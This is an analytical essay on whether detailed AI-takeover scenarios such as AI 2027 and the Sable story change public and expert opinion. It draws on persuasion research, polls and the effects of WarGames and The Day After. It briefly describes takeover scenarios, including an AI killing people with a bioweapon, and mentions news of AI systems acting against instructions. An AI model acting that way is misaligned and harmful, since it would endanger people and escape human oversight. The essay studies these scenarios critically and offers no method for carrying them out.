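Suppose too that each step is 80% likely, given that all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that the first two both happen is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, and the chance that all five happen is about 33%. A reader who finds every step plausible may finish about 80% confident in the whole story, even though it is about twice as likely to be false as true. With ten such steps, the chance would be about 11%.

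However, 33% is the probability of this particular route, and AI could take over in other ways. If the other routes together have a 10% chance, the total probability of takeover is 43%. The probability of one scenario is therefore a minimum for the probability of its outcome, and it is a mistake to dismiss takeover because one detailed story about it is improbable. It is also a mistake to multiply probabilities that were estimated for each step in isolation. A company that has already ignored several warnings is more likely than an average company to ignore the next, so the later steps may deserve much higher probabilities.

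### How much stories persuade

A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments. Several meta-analyses of persuasion report this average as a correlation, r, which is 0 if the message makes no difference and 1 if it completely determines what people think. *Evidence of Heterogeneity in the Direction and Magnitude of Narrative Effects* (Xu, Winett and Niederdeppe, 2021) reviews the main ones.

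A 2016 meta-analysis by Kurt Braddock and James Dillard compared people who received a story with people who received no message. The average effects were r = .17 for beliefs, .19 for attitudes and .17 for intentions, so stories seem to affect all three about equally. Xu and colleagues give −.23 for behaviour, but they describe stories as promoting behaviour, so the minus sign is probably a misprint. An effect of .17 is modest. If you picked one person from each group at random, the one who had received the story would hold the view closer to it about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if stories had no effect.

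But a good argument would also persuade more people than no message at all. A 2015 meta-analysis by Fuyuan Shen and colleagues compared health stories with health messages that were not stories, and found an average advantage for stories of only r = .06, or about 53% against 50% by the same measure. Printed stories had no average advantage. AI 2027 is mainly a printed story, so this result gives little reason to assume that it persuaded more people than a plain essay would have. The result casts less doubt on the film versions.

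The effect also varies a lot around that average. Daniel O'Keefe and Hans Hoeken reanalysed the same data and estimated that the effect in a future experiment could plausibly fall anywhere from −.11 to .24, so a particular story could easily do worse than a plain argument.

There is modest support for the idea that stories reduce resistance. A 2020 meta-analysis by Chelsea Ratcliff and Ye Sun found that stories produced slightly less counter-arguing than other messages (r = −.13). In two other meta-analyses, people who were more absorbed in a story also tended to agree with it more, a considerably stronger correlation (about .32 or .33). This doesn't show that stories absorb people more than arguments do, and as of 2021, Xu and colleagues knew of no published average for that difference.

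It is harder to say how long the effects last. Green and Brock measured beliefs in the same session as the reading, so the change could have faded by the next morning. More than twenty years later, in a review of this research, Green and Appel (2024) still claimed only that stories change people "at least temporarily". A brief effect might be enough to get someone to sign a petition that evening, but it could hardly explain a policy that takes two years to write, unless the reader had also learned something or kept returning to the subject.

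### When detail misleads and when it helps

The case against detailed scenarios follows fairly directly from the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman compare the political analyst with a lawyer who fills in guesses about a suspect's motive. The guesses make the case more coherent and convincing, but they can only lower the probability that the whole account is true. Yudkowsky made the same point about predictions of the future in *Conjunction Fallacy*, long before he wrote the Sable story. He asked readers to consider how many details their favourite futurist attaches to a prediction.

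Another problem, which Tversky and Kahneman note, is that scenarios favour outcomes that follow from a chain of likely steps, such as a plan's success, over equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. An AI's plan could fail because an engineer got suspicious, a data centre lost power, or some other unlikely event occurred. Each of these events is too improbable to be a natural next step in a story, so the author leaves it out and the plan succeeds.

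Defenders of scenarios can reply that abstract arguments need just as many things to be true. The claim that AI will escape human control also assumes that somebody builds a powerful system, that its goals are wrong and that people fail to stop it in time. An essay can leave these assumptions unstated, but someone writing a month-by-month story has to decide who does what and when. A vaguer claim is more probable than the story only if it actually allows for more possible futures.

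Specific claims also invite specific objections. Steve Newman, for example, objected to the pace of research in AI 2027, and Wei Dai objected to Agent-4's failure to react. The statement that a superintelligence would outwit us is much harder to fault so precisely. But Newman and Dai were unusual readers. A reader absorbed in the plot may not notice the same problems, so a scenario's details may help a community find its mistakes while misleading many of its members.

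Another defence is that one scenario can represent many similar ones. In the "race" ending of AI 2027, the AI kills people with a bioweapon. If it used drones instead, the rest of the argument would hardly change, and a reader worried about the general pattern would be right to ignore the choice of weapon. The defence fails when the conclusion depends on a detail. The suddenness of AI progress is one such detail, if Collier is right about its effect on policy. Readers can't always tell which details matter unless the authors tell them.

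Tversky and Kahneman accept part of this defence. They think scenarios can usefully stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and set limits on its probability. They object to using scenarios as the main way to estimate how likely an outcome is.

Both sides are right about different uses of the same story. Detail helps a reader judge whether takeover could happen at all, or which step is weakest, but it is more likely to mislead a reader who wants to know how probable takeover is, because how well the story is told affects their estimate. The reader's earlier beliefs also matter. Someone who put the risk near zero because they couldn't think of a way it could happen has a good reason to raise their estimate after seeing a plausible one, though the story is no guide to how much. Someone who had already allowed for many possible routes should hardly change their estimate after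 reading about one of them, unless the text also contains new evidence.

### Long scenarios and expert readers

AI 2027 is much longer than the stories in these experiments, but length may not be the most important difference. In absorption scores that Green and Brock collected for several stories, a ten-page classic, Liam O'Flaherty's "The Sniper", averaged about 74, while a twenty-page detective story from a popular magazine averaged 59. If quality counts for more than length, Scott Alexander's rewriting may have contributed more to AI 2027's effect than its length did. A longer text also gives readers more chances to notice something unconvincing or give up, and website visitors often do stop early, unlike students in a laboratory, who usually finish what the experimenter gives them.

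The laboratory stories also aren't presented as attempts to persuade. Green and Brock think this is partly why readers resist them so little, since people read stories for pleasure and find few prompts to be critical. AI 2027, however, calls itself a forecast, comes with supporting research and asks readers to disagree. The Sable story appears in the middle of a book whose title states its conclusion. Both probably provoke more counter-arguing than the laboratory stories do.

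Expert knowledge could make a reader more or less absorbed in a takeover story. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, Green had 152 students read about a gay man at his college fraternity's reunion. Those who found the story more realistic were more absorbed, as were those who already knew something about its themes. An AI researcher might therefore be more absorbed than an outsider in scenes set at OpenBrain. But the researcher would also notice technical mistakes that an outsider would miss, which could make the story seem less realistic.

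Experts can also commit the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 hospital doctors to rank how probable various symptoms were in a patient with a blood clot in the lung, and gave them similar problems about other patients. Breathlessness is common in such cases and partial paralysis is rare. The doctors tended to rank the two together as more probable than paralysis alone, and across all the problems they made this kind of mistake 91% of the time.

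Training in statistics helps only when the comparison is obvious. When 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses rated just the two statements about Linda, only 36% rated the more detailed one as more likely. But when the two statements were part of a list of eight, 85% of a group of doctoral students in decision science made that mistake. Scenario readers are in an even harder position, because they usually have no simpler version of the forecast to compare it with.

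In the experiment most relevant to policymakers, Xu and colleagues wrote two messages supporting childcare policies and tested them on a large sample of American adults and on state legislators. One was a 671-word story about Alisha and Jason, a working couple in Denver who struggle to find affordable childcare. The other was a 521-word argument for the same policies, without any characters. Among members of the public who had opposed the policies beforehand, the story won more support than the argument. But legislators who read the story were less willing to promote the policies. Most of that difference seems to have come from Republicans who already opposed them.

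Legislators also argued more with the story than with the plain argument. So did the adults in the large public sample, who found the story less absorbing than the argument. When Xu and colleagues repeated the test on 500 people from an online research site, readers did not argue more with the story, and they found it more absorbing than the argument. The text was the same each time, so the differences must come from the readers or from how the researchers recruited them.

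The legislators' result comes from 297 people who agreed to take part and spent at least 20 seconds on the message, out of about 7,500 whom the researchers could have contacted. Childcare was also already a partisan subject, and legislators may have had firmer opinions about it than most politicians had about AI takeover in 2025, so it would be rash to predict that AI 2027 backfires with politicians. But a story's success with the public is weak evidence that it will persuade a legislator. Experiments with messages about AI are a better guide to public opinion. People who role-play a takeover may respond more like Carroll's students, who had to do the imagining themselves, than like people who only read about one.

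## Evidence on public opinion about AI takeover

The largest experiment on messages about AI risk used news headlines rather than stories. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) surveyed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe for humanity, while others read about its benefits or about harms it already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. The catastrophe headlines increased worry about catastrophe without reducing worry about present harms, which remained greater.

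A headline alone is enough to raise people's stated concern, at least while they are taking the survey. This makes it harder to tell whether the scenario in AI 2027 worries readers, because those who finish it more worried may be reacting to the claim alone that AI could kill everyone.

Hoes and Gilardi tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. When Hoes announced the result, she called the extinction worry "sci-fi doom". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, objects to the phrase but says it suggests that any bias would have run against the finding. In the University of Zurich's press release, Hoes claimed only that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

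A survey can't test every version of the complaint that talk of extinction is a distraction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes one version in which such talk increases hype and investment in AI, and the hype draws attention away from present harms. It replies that a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people worry about extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals, but treats the effect on institutions' agendas and funding as an open question. That seems right, because a regulator has to divide a limited budget between risks even if people can worry about both.

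Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises when the message is about near-term harms, such as lost jobs, unstable relationships and poor mental health. They argue that extinction messages do badly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find nothing in the message that resembles their own lives. A detailed scenario might help with the last problem, though the people in AI 2027 are mostly executives, officials and AI researchers. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation and one for the agency Blue State, and they were interested in mobilising people rather than changing what people think is probable. Because their test compares messages about different harms, it also can't show whether a detailed story about takeover works better than an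 abstract argument about it.

### An experiment that would test AI 2027

No published experiment seems to have compared the effects of AI 2027, the film of it or the Sable chapters with those of an abstract argument. Researchers could do this without much difficulty by asking several thousand adults how likely they think AI takeover is and when they expect AGI, then randomly assigning each of them to read one of three texts of equal length. The first would be a condensed AI 2027 with the "race" ending. The second would make the same claims about automated research, misaligned goals and competition with China, but without characters, dates or plot. The third would be about something unrelated. Participants would answer the same questions straight afterwards and again a month later, to check whether any effect fades.

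The sample would have to be fairly large. Suppose the story has the same small advantage over the argument that stories had in the meta-analysis of health messages (r = .06), which is about 0.12 of a standard deviation. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the experimenter would need 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.12², or about 1,090 people per text. Three texts would need about 3,300 people, a third as many as Hoes and Gilardi had, plus some more to allow for those who don't come back after a month.

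The experimenter could also check for the conjunction fallacy by asking half of the story's readers how likely the takeover in the story is, and the other half how likely takeover is by any route. If the average answer were higher for the story's route, the story would have misled its readers in the way Tversky and Kahneman described. The experimenter should include everyone who received a text in the results, even those who gave up halfway, because people who finish a takeover story are probably the ones who find it convincing.

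### Weeks of argument among experts

People who already know the subject are much harder to persuade. In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The worried half were experts on the subject, and the sceptical half were mostly superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. They spent eight weeks discussing each other's arguments and looking for events that could happen before 2030 and would change their minds.

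The institute published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The worried group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. One of the most informative near-term events the participants identified would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

Both groups might well give different numbers now, after three years of rapid progress in AI. But if eight weeks of argument with informed opponents moved people this little, a few hours with a scenario probably won't change an expert's settled opinion. This is consistent with headlines having moved the public, since most people have thought about the question far less.

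*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts, asking what they found most implausible about a set text and what they saw as the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk. One expert answered that the current approach does not lead to general AI. Another was more worried about "evil corporations" than evil AI, and a third thought the biggest risk was that people would rule catastrophe out. A more detailed takeover scenario would do little to persuade the first two, since they reject its premise.

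*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a newer and much larger survey, which covered more kinds of harm. Each of the 272 experts chose, from 24 risks, the three that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), centralisation of power (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%), and loss of a shared reality and dangerous AI capabilities (21.6% each). If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so even the top risk was chosen only about twice as often as chance would predict. None of the top five is AI takeover as such, though dangerous capabilities come close. The question also covered only the years to 2030, so experts who feared a later takeover had no reason to choose it.

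### Polls before and after each work

The wording of poll questions about AI changes the answers a lot. In June 2025, 43% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September 2026 that 73% were concerned future AI systems could "potentially threaten human survival". The 30-point gap doesn't measure a rise in concern over those 15 months, because the second statement is milder and far more people will agree to it. With similarly mild wording, YouGov found that 75% of people in Britain were already concerned in December 2025 that AI "could pose a threat to humanity".

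Measuring a trend requires asking the same question repeatedly, and Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out that long-running, comparable data on AI is rare. The most relevant series is YouGov's. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how worried they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In total, 46% were concerned, with 19% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. YouGov then worried that it had influenced the answers by treating extinction as possible and by first asking about a proposed pause in AI development. It asked again with both problems fixed and got almost the same result.

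The Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports a longer time series, but for a vaguer question. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally excited and concerned. A respondent could reasonably answer "more concerned" because their bank's chatbot annoys them.

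| Question, US only | Before *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) | Before AI 2027 (April 2025) | After AI 2027 | After the book (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov: concerned that AI will end the human race | 43% (Nov 2023) | 37% (Mar 2025) | 43% (June 2025) | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives (Sept 2026) |
| YouGov: AI's effects on society will be negative | – | 40% (Mar 2025) | 47% (June 2025) | 46% (Apr 2026) |
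| Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited | 52% (2023) | 51% (Aug 2024) | 50% (June 2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
| YouGov: workers concerned about losing their job, hours or pay to AI | 35% (Mar 2024) | 34% (Aug 2024) | 35% (June 2025) | 36% (Apr 2026) |

Fear of extinction rose from 37% to 43% between March and June 2025, but it is doubtful that AI 2027, which came out on 3 April, caused the rise. Each poll had a margin of error of about 4 points, so the margin on the difference between them is nearly 6, about as large as the rise. The June figure was also no higher than the one YouGov (2023) recorded in November 2023, long before the scenario existed. And the share of people who expected AI to be bad for society had already risen from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025.

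Fear of extinction fell by 6 points between the November 2023 and March 2025 polls, and *Situational Awareness* was published during that time. This fall is not good evidence that Aschenbrenner's essays reassured the public, and the rise after *AI 2027* is no better evidence that the scenario had an effect.

General attitudes hardly changed over the following year, even though it included the 80,000 Hours film, Yudkowsky and Soares's book and most of the press coverage of both. In March 2025, before AI 2027, 54% of respondents to YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described themselves as cautious about advances in AI and 47% as concerned. Both figures were the same in YouGov's *AI* (2026), from a survey that ended on 2 April 2026. The share who called themselves sceptical fell from 44% to 38%, which could mean that more people had come to believe in AI's abilities. The only big jump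 in Pew's series, from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, came before any of the three works appeared. ChatGPT had come out about two weeks before the 2022 poll and became widely known between the two polls.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By September 2026, the share had risen by 19 points among liberals and fallen by one point among conservatives. Writers of takeover scenarios had made some effort to reach conservatives, with Kokotajlo appearing on Glenn Beck's show and Soares on Steve Bannon's. They may have persuaded some listeners, but conservatives as a whole were no more worried than before. The split looks more like the result of party politics than of a story that convinced readers on both sides.

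### Jobs, data centres and children

Much of the public's worry about AI is about things other than losing control of it, and the clearest increase is in the share of people who expect AI to destroy jobs. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of adults who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. The share who told Gallup that AI would reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years rose from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026, and by 13 points among adults under 30. People are less worried about their own jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers fear technology will make their job obsolete, up 7 points in a year.

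The timing of the increase doesn't fit well with the book having caused it. In February 2026, 63% of respondents told YouGov (2026) that AI would reduce the number of jobs, which was not significantly different from the share in September 2025, when the book went on sale.

Opposition to data centres is a separate issue from concern about AI takeover. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports a Gallup finding that seven in ten Americans opposed having one near them and 48% were strongly opposed. People can oppose a data centre because of noise or electricity bills and have no opinion about superintelligence.

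In a 2026 YouGov survey about technology in general, 79% of Americans said they were concerned about its effect on children's development, and 41% said they were concerned that some technology would end the human race. Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?* ranked 16 worries about AI and found that misinformation, scams and authoritarian control came well ahead of the other 13.

Quinnipiac asked the most useful question for separating takeover from other dangers, which was whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Humans were the greater concern for 52% and AI agents for 33%. So a large part of the 73% who were concerned about human survival may have been thinking mainly of terrorists, hackers or hostile governments rather than AI takeover.

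The other figure that seems to be about loss of control is from late September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. In the poll, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, and about eight in ten thought keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government. But about as many wanted the government to protect workers. Respondents could call several things very important without choosing between them, so the result doesn't show that they would give up anything for human control. "Human control" could also mean that a doctor should check an AI's diagnosis, or that a person should decide whether a drone fires.

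### The 4% forecast

Gallup asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Interviewers offer no list of answers, so respondents name only issues that come to mind unprompted. In the scenario AI 2027, only 4% of Americans name AI in Gallup's 2027 poll, even though AIs can by then hack on their own. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained thought this underestimated how angry the public would be.

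Kokotajlo and colleagues stood by the number, arguing that AI's most frightening abilities would stay secret and that Gallup poll results are hard to shift even on subjects that worry many people. Climate change had scored 1% the month before, and they doubted that a hacking AI would soon worry people more than four times as much.

So far the forecast looks sensible, and possibly too high. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table has no separate category for AI. The nearest one, "Advancement of computers/technology", stood at 1% in September 2026, the latest month in the table. In a typical Gallup sample of about 1,000 people, that is ten people, some of whom may have been thinking of phones or social media. Some people who are worried about AI and jobs may also have said "unemployment", which Gallup would count elsewhere. The poll came amid news about AI systems acting against instructions.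 In *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) blame that news for a backlash among voters. The figure would have to quadruple to reach 4%, but the forecast concerns 2027, so it is too early to score.

The 1% and 73% figures are compatible because most people will agree that AI could be dangerous if asked, but very few bring it up themselves. The Argument, an American magazine, found the same pattern in its own poll, where about a quarter of voters thought AI could cause human extinction but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Its analysts also warned that opinion can change quickly once a theoretical danger becomes real, and feared that it would take a crisis to change it.

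### Why national polls can't credit a story

Even a large and certain rise in these polls would not show that AI 2027 had caused it, because too few respondents could have read the scenario. Its website had about one million visitors worldwide in its first weeks, and the United States has roughly 265 million adults. If every visitor had been an American adult who went from unconcerned to concerned, the national figure would have risen by about 0.4 points. YouGov measured a rise of 6 points between March and June 2025, or about 16 million people. Even if all the visitors had been American adults, YouGov's June sample of 1,112 would be expected to include about four of them, and fewer who had read to the end.

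The film reached many more people, but it came out in July, after that poll. By March 2026 it had 10 million views. Even if each view came from a different American adult, the viewers would make up just under 4% of the adult population, and the average view lasted less than a third of the film. Many viewers must also have lived abroad or been worried already. The film's direct effect on a national poll was almost certainly well under one percentage point, which is too small for a survey of 1,000 or even 3,000 people to detect.

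Rising worry in other countries also suggests broader causes. In Australia, the share of people who thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits rose from 52% in 2024 to 64% in 2026, according to the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026). In the United States, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) mentions company leaders' calls for a slowdown and election campaigns about data centres, each of which reached far more voters than any of the three works.

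The scenarios could still influence the public indirectly. A few thousand readers could affect national opinion if they included people whom many others listen to. A company executive who calls for a slowdown may have read a scenario, or employ people who have. A journalist who has read AI 2027 may describe a misbehaving AI agent as the start of a larger problem, where another would treat it as a software fault. Donors and campaigners may pay for advertisements that take their message from the book without naming it. In all of these cases, public opinion would change without the public reading the scenarios, and poll results would look the same if the executive, the journalist and the donor had reached their views some other way.

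Pollsters could narrow this down cheaply by asking people where they first came across the idea that AI might escape human control, and whether they have heard of AI 2027 or the book. People remember such things poorly, and those who have heard of AI 2027 were probably more interested in AI to begin with. But if almost nobody who had recently become worried could name a scenario, a film or an interview with one of the authors, any remaining influence must have come through other people, and researchers could look for it in what those people read, said and did.

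## Films and novels that moved officials to change security policy

Few of the officials who may have read AI 2027 have published diaries or released their papers. Historians know much more about how officials reacted to two films from 1983, because the US government has since opened many of its records from that year. Even so, the best-known details of those reactions come mostly from people recalling them decades later, and writers often repeat these accounts without checking them against the records.

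### WarGames and computer security

*WarGames* is a thriller about a teenager who dials into a military computer, thinks he has found a game and nearly starts a nuclear war. It opened in American cinemas on 3 June 1983, and President Ronald Reagan watched it the next day at Camp David, the presidential retreat. The Reagan Library's list of White House and Camp David screenings includes the film under 4 June.

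Reagan saw *WarGames* so quickly because one of its writers, Lawrence Lasker, knew the family. Lasker's parents had often had the Reagans to dinner. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, Lasker recalls phoning Nancy Reagan's office to arrange the screening.

*'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016) recounts the most famous part of the story, drawing on interviews with participants and papers from the Reagan Library. On 8 June, Reagan met his national security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss arms talks. He put down his index cards and described the plot of *WarGames* at length, while some of the lawmakers tried not to smile. Then he asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later, Vessey told him that the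 problem was much worse than he thought.

The president's schedule for that Wednesday (Reagan Library, 1983) includes a national security briefing but doesn't record what anyone said. The wording of the question and answer seems to come mostly from memories more than thirty years old. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was in the room at Camp David, remembers Nancy Reagan asking "Could that really happen?" as soon as the film ended. Perhaps both Reagans asked it, or perhaps one story has changed over time to resemble the other. Weinberg does confirm that the president later brought the film up with a group of congressmen.

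Vessey could answer within a week because he gave the question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who already knew about the problem. Latham was a former analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. He knew that the NSA had been breaking into Soviet and Chinese systems for years, and he assumed that those countries could learn to do the same. Kaplan traces the worry back to Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, who warned in 1967 that once many people could connect to a computer from outside, anyone with the right skills could break in and take secret files.

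Ware had also advised Lasker and his co-writer, Walter Parkes, on the film. When they asked whether their plot was plausible, he told them that some officers left a connection open so they could work from home at weekends. Reagan was therefore asking his generals about a weakness that a government adviser had described to the screenwriters. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, calls this the "WarGames Effect". He says scientists advise on frightening films partly to win support for something they already want done.

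Only 16 years passed between Ware's paper and the film, so Kaplan can't be quite right that Ware's warnings went unheeded for decades. Ware led a military panel on computer security that reported in 1970, James Anderson led another that reported in 1972, and the Pentagon set up a computer security centre at the NSA in 1981. But none of this seems to have brought computer security to presidents' attention.

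What happened next is better documented. On 29 August 1983, about twelve weeks after Reagan's question, Ken deGraffenreid of the National Security Council staff convened a small group to rewrite a November 1977 directive on protecting government telecommunications. The NSA brought a draft to the first meeting. A CIA official described these events in a memo of 7 September, which survives with the draft in the CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). The official noted that the draft also covered computers, a significant change in scope, and that the NSA's proposed role was controversial.

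Neither the memo nor the draft mentions *WarGames*. This is only weak evidence against the film's influence, because the official was warning a superior about a dispute between agencies and had little reason to mention a film the president had watched in June. The memo does show that the staff had an old policy to revise and an agency that wanted to revise it.

Other people wanted a new policy too. That summer the press reported that a group of Milwaukee teenagers had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. In October, Congress's auditors at the GAO called for a comprehensive policy on computer security in *Telecommunications Security and Privacy* (1983). A House subcommittee published recommendations in April 1984. After Reagan issued his directive, the auditors told Congress in *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive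 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) that it was in line with the main thrust of the subcommittee's recommendations on sensitive information.

On 17 September 1984, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (White House, 1984). It extended the 1977 policy to computers and ordered departments to protect sensitive government information even when it was unclassified. It made the NSA's director "National Manager", with authority to examine government systems for weaknesses and approve their security standards. It also created a committee of departments and military services to write detailed rules, and a steering group of cabinet members to oversee it. Most of this was already in the NSA's draft from the previous summer.

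Reagan's directive told the government to encourage, advise and, where appropriate, help private companies. This is milder than Kaplan's description of it as putting the NSA in charge of securing all the country's computers, including those of businesses and individuals. Representative Jack Brooks still objected to giving a spy agency any such domestic role and sponsored a bill to override the directive. The Senate passed the bill on 21 December 1987, according to Ware's *Computer Security Policy Issues* (1987). In July 1990 President George H. W. Bush signed a revised directive, which the National Security Council (1992) later released in part.

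Popular accounts have also understated what the directive did. MEL Magazine reports that privacy concerns kept the new committee from forming. But in October 1986 the Systems Security Steering Group issued the *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986), the second policy in a series named after that committee.

The film probably brought the rewrite forward and gave it the president's attention, though nobody can say by how much. It had less effect on the contents, which came from people who had worried about the problem for years. Reagan himself may have been worried about something else. Weinberg, writing in the Washington Times (2018), remembers him as troubled by the risk of an accidental nuclear launch, and says the film reinforced his dislike of nuclear weapons but did not change his thinking. His staff answered a question about hacking because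 they could do something about that part.

*WarGames* may have had a more direct effect in Congress. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that members watched clips in key hearings and described the film as a realistic picture of the threat. Congress passed the first federal law against hacking in 1984 and replaced it in 1986 with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which is still the main one.

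### The Day After

*The Day After* is a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Reagan watched a tape of it at Camp David on 10 October 1983, six weeks before the broadcast. In *Diary Entry* (Reagan, 1983), he called it "very effective" and wrote that it had left him "greatly depressed". This is better evidence than any that survives for *WarGames*, because he wrote it within hours of watching. People who quote the line often leave out his conclusion that the United States had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war, a policy he already held before he saw the film.

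White House staff were also preparing for the broadcast. One of their files from October contains *When the Button Was Pushed* (Rosenberg, 1983), a *Los Angeles Times* column that called the film utterly bleak and argued that nothing mattered compared with ending the nuclear threat. Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1983) for 18 November describes the film as "anti-nuke" propaganda and adds that "we're going to take it over", meaning that the administration planned to present it as a reason to continue its existing policy.

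ABC broadcast the film on 20 November to about 100 million people, the largest audience for a television film up to then. *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012), a history of how Americans received the film, describes how the plan worked. Secretary of State George Shultz appeared on ABC immediately afterwards and said the film showed why nuclear war was unacceptable, a principle that had been the basis of American policy for decades. Two days later, Reagan said people had learned nothing from it that they didn't already know.

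Supporters of a nuclear freeze, a halt to the production of new weapons, had hoped for much more. They organised viewing parties and candlelit vigils, and members of one doctors' group appeared on more than 150 television programmes around the time of the broadcast. Conservatives had feared panic, but neither side got what it expected. Volunteers set up telephone lines for distressed viewers, but few viewers called.

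For *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening of the broadcast, some before the film and some after. Views on weapons and nuclear war did not change noticeably, but Reagan's standing improved. One reason may be that opinion had little room to change. Overpeck reports that as many as eight in ten Americans already supported a freeze in 1982, and Powell points out that the public's expectation of nuclear war had peaked that year.

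Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found larger effects because they asked about different things. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again after it. In the second survey, respondents thought about nuclear war more, rated their chances of surviving one lower and felt less able to help prevent it, yet they were more likely to say they would take part in anti-nuclear activities. The two results are compatible if the film made an existing fear more vivid without changing anyone's views on missiles. Many of the changes also appeared among people who hadn't watched. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the public controversy, though other news in those weeks could have had the same effect.

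Some people claim that *The Day After* changed Reagan and so helped end the arms race. Lowry writes in *How ‘The Day After’ brought Americans together* that the film almost surely helped hasten the end of the Cold War, and Lawfare's *The Chatter Podcast* credits it with changing Reagan's thinking about nuclear war. A historian interviewed in the Open University's *The Day After 40 years on* thinks people are inclined to believe the film changed Reagan because he had been an actor.

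This view has some support. Reagan softened his tone towards the Soviet Union in a speech on 16 January 1984, three months after he saw the film. But he had several other reasons to think about nuclear war around then. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* describes briefings he received on the American war plan in 1982. He had another briefing on 18 November 1983, based on work he had requested in October 1981, and called it "most sobering" in his diary.

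In early November 1983, NATO also ran Able Archer 83, an exercise that rehearsed the steps leading to nuclear war. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018) states that the exercise almost started a nuclear war. The Bangor Daily News' *Lessons from Reagan 1983 war scare* (2013) reports only that the Soviets may have mistaken it for preparations to attack. It adds that the war scare led Reagan to conclude that Soviet leaders feared the West more than he had realised. In his diary on 18 November, he wrote that they were "paranoid about being attacked". *The Day After*, a film about families in Kansas, is unlikely to have given him that idea, but the diary entry doesn't mention Able Archer either.

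Reagan's next actions are hard to reconcile with the idea that the film converted him. He went ahead with new missiles in Europe, and Overpeck finds no immediate effect on his foreign policy. Overpeck concludes from Reagan's memoirs that the film strengthened Reagan's belief that nobody could win a nuclear war. But Reagan responded by speeding up research on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed shield against missiles that he had announced that March. He and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev did not sign their treaty banning medium-range missiles until December 1987. Gorbachev had come to power only in 1985, after three Soviet leaders died in less than three years.

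The most quoted evidence for the influence of *The Day After* is a telegram in which Reagan supposedly told its director, Nicholas Meyer, that the film had played a part in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Meyer said in 2010 that the telegram was a myth.

### The Cobra Event and Mission: Impossible

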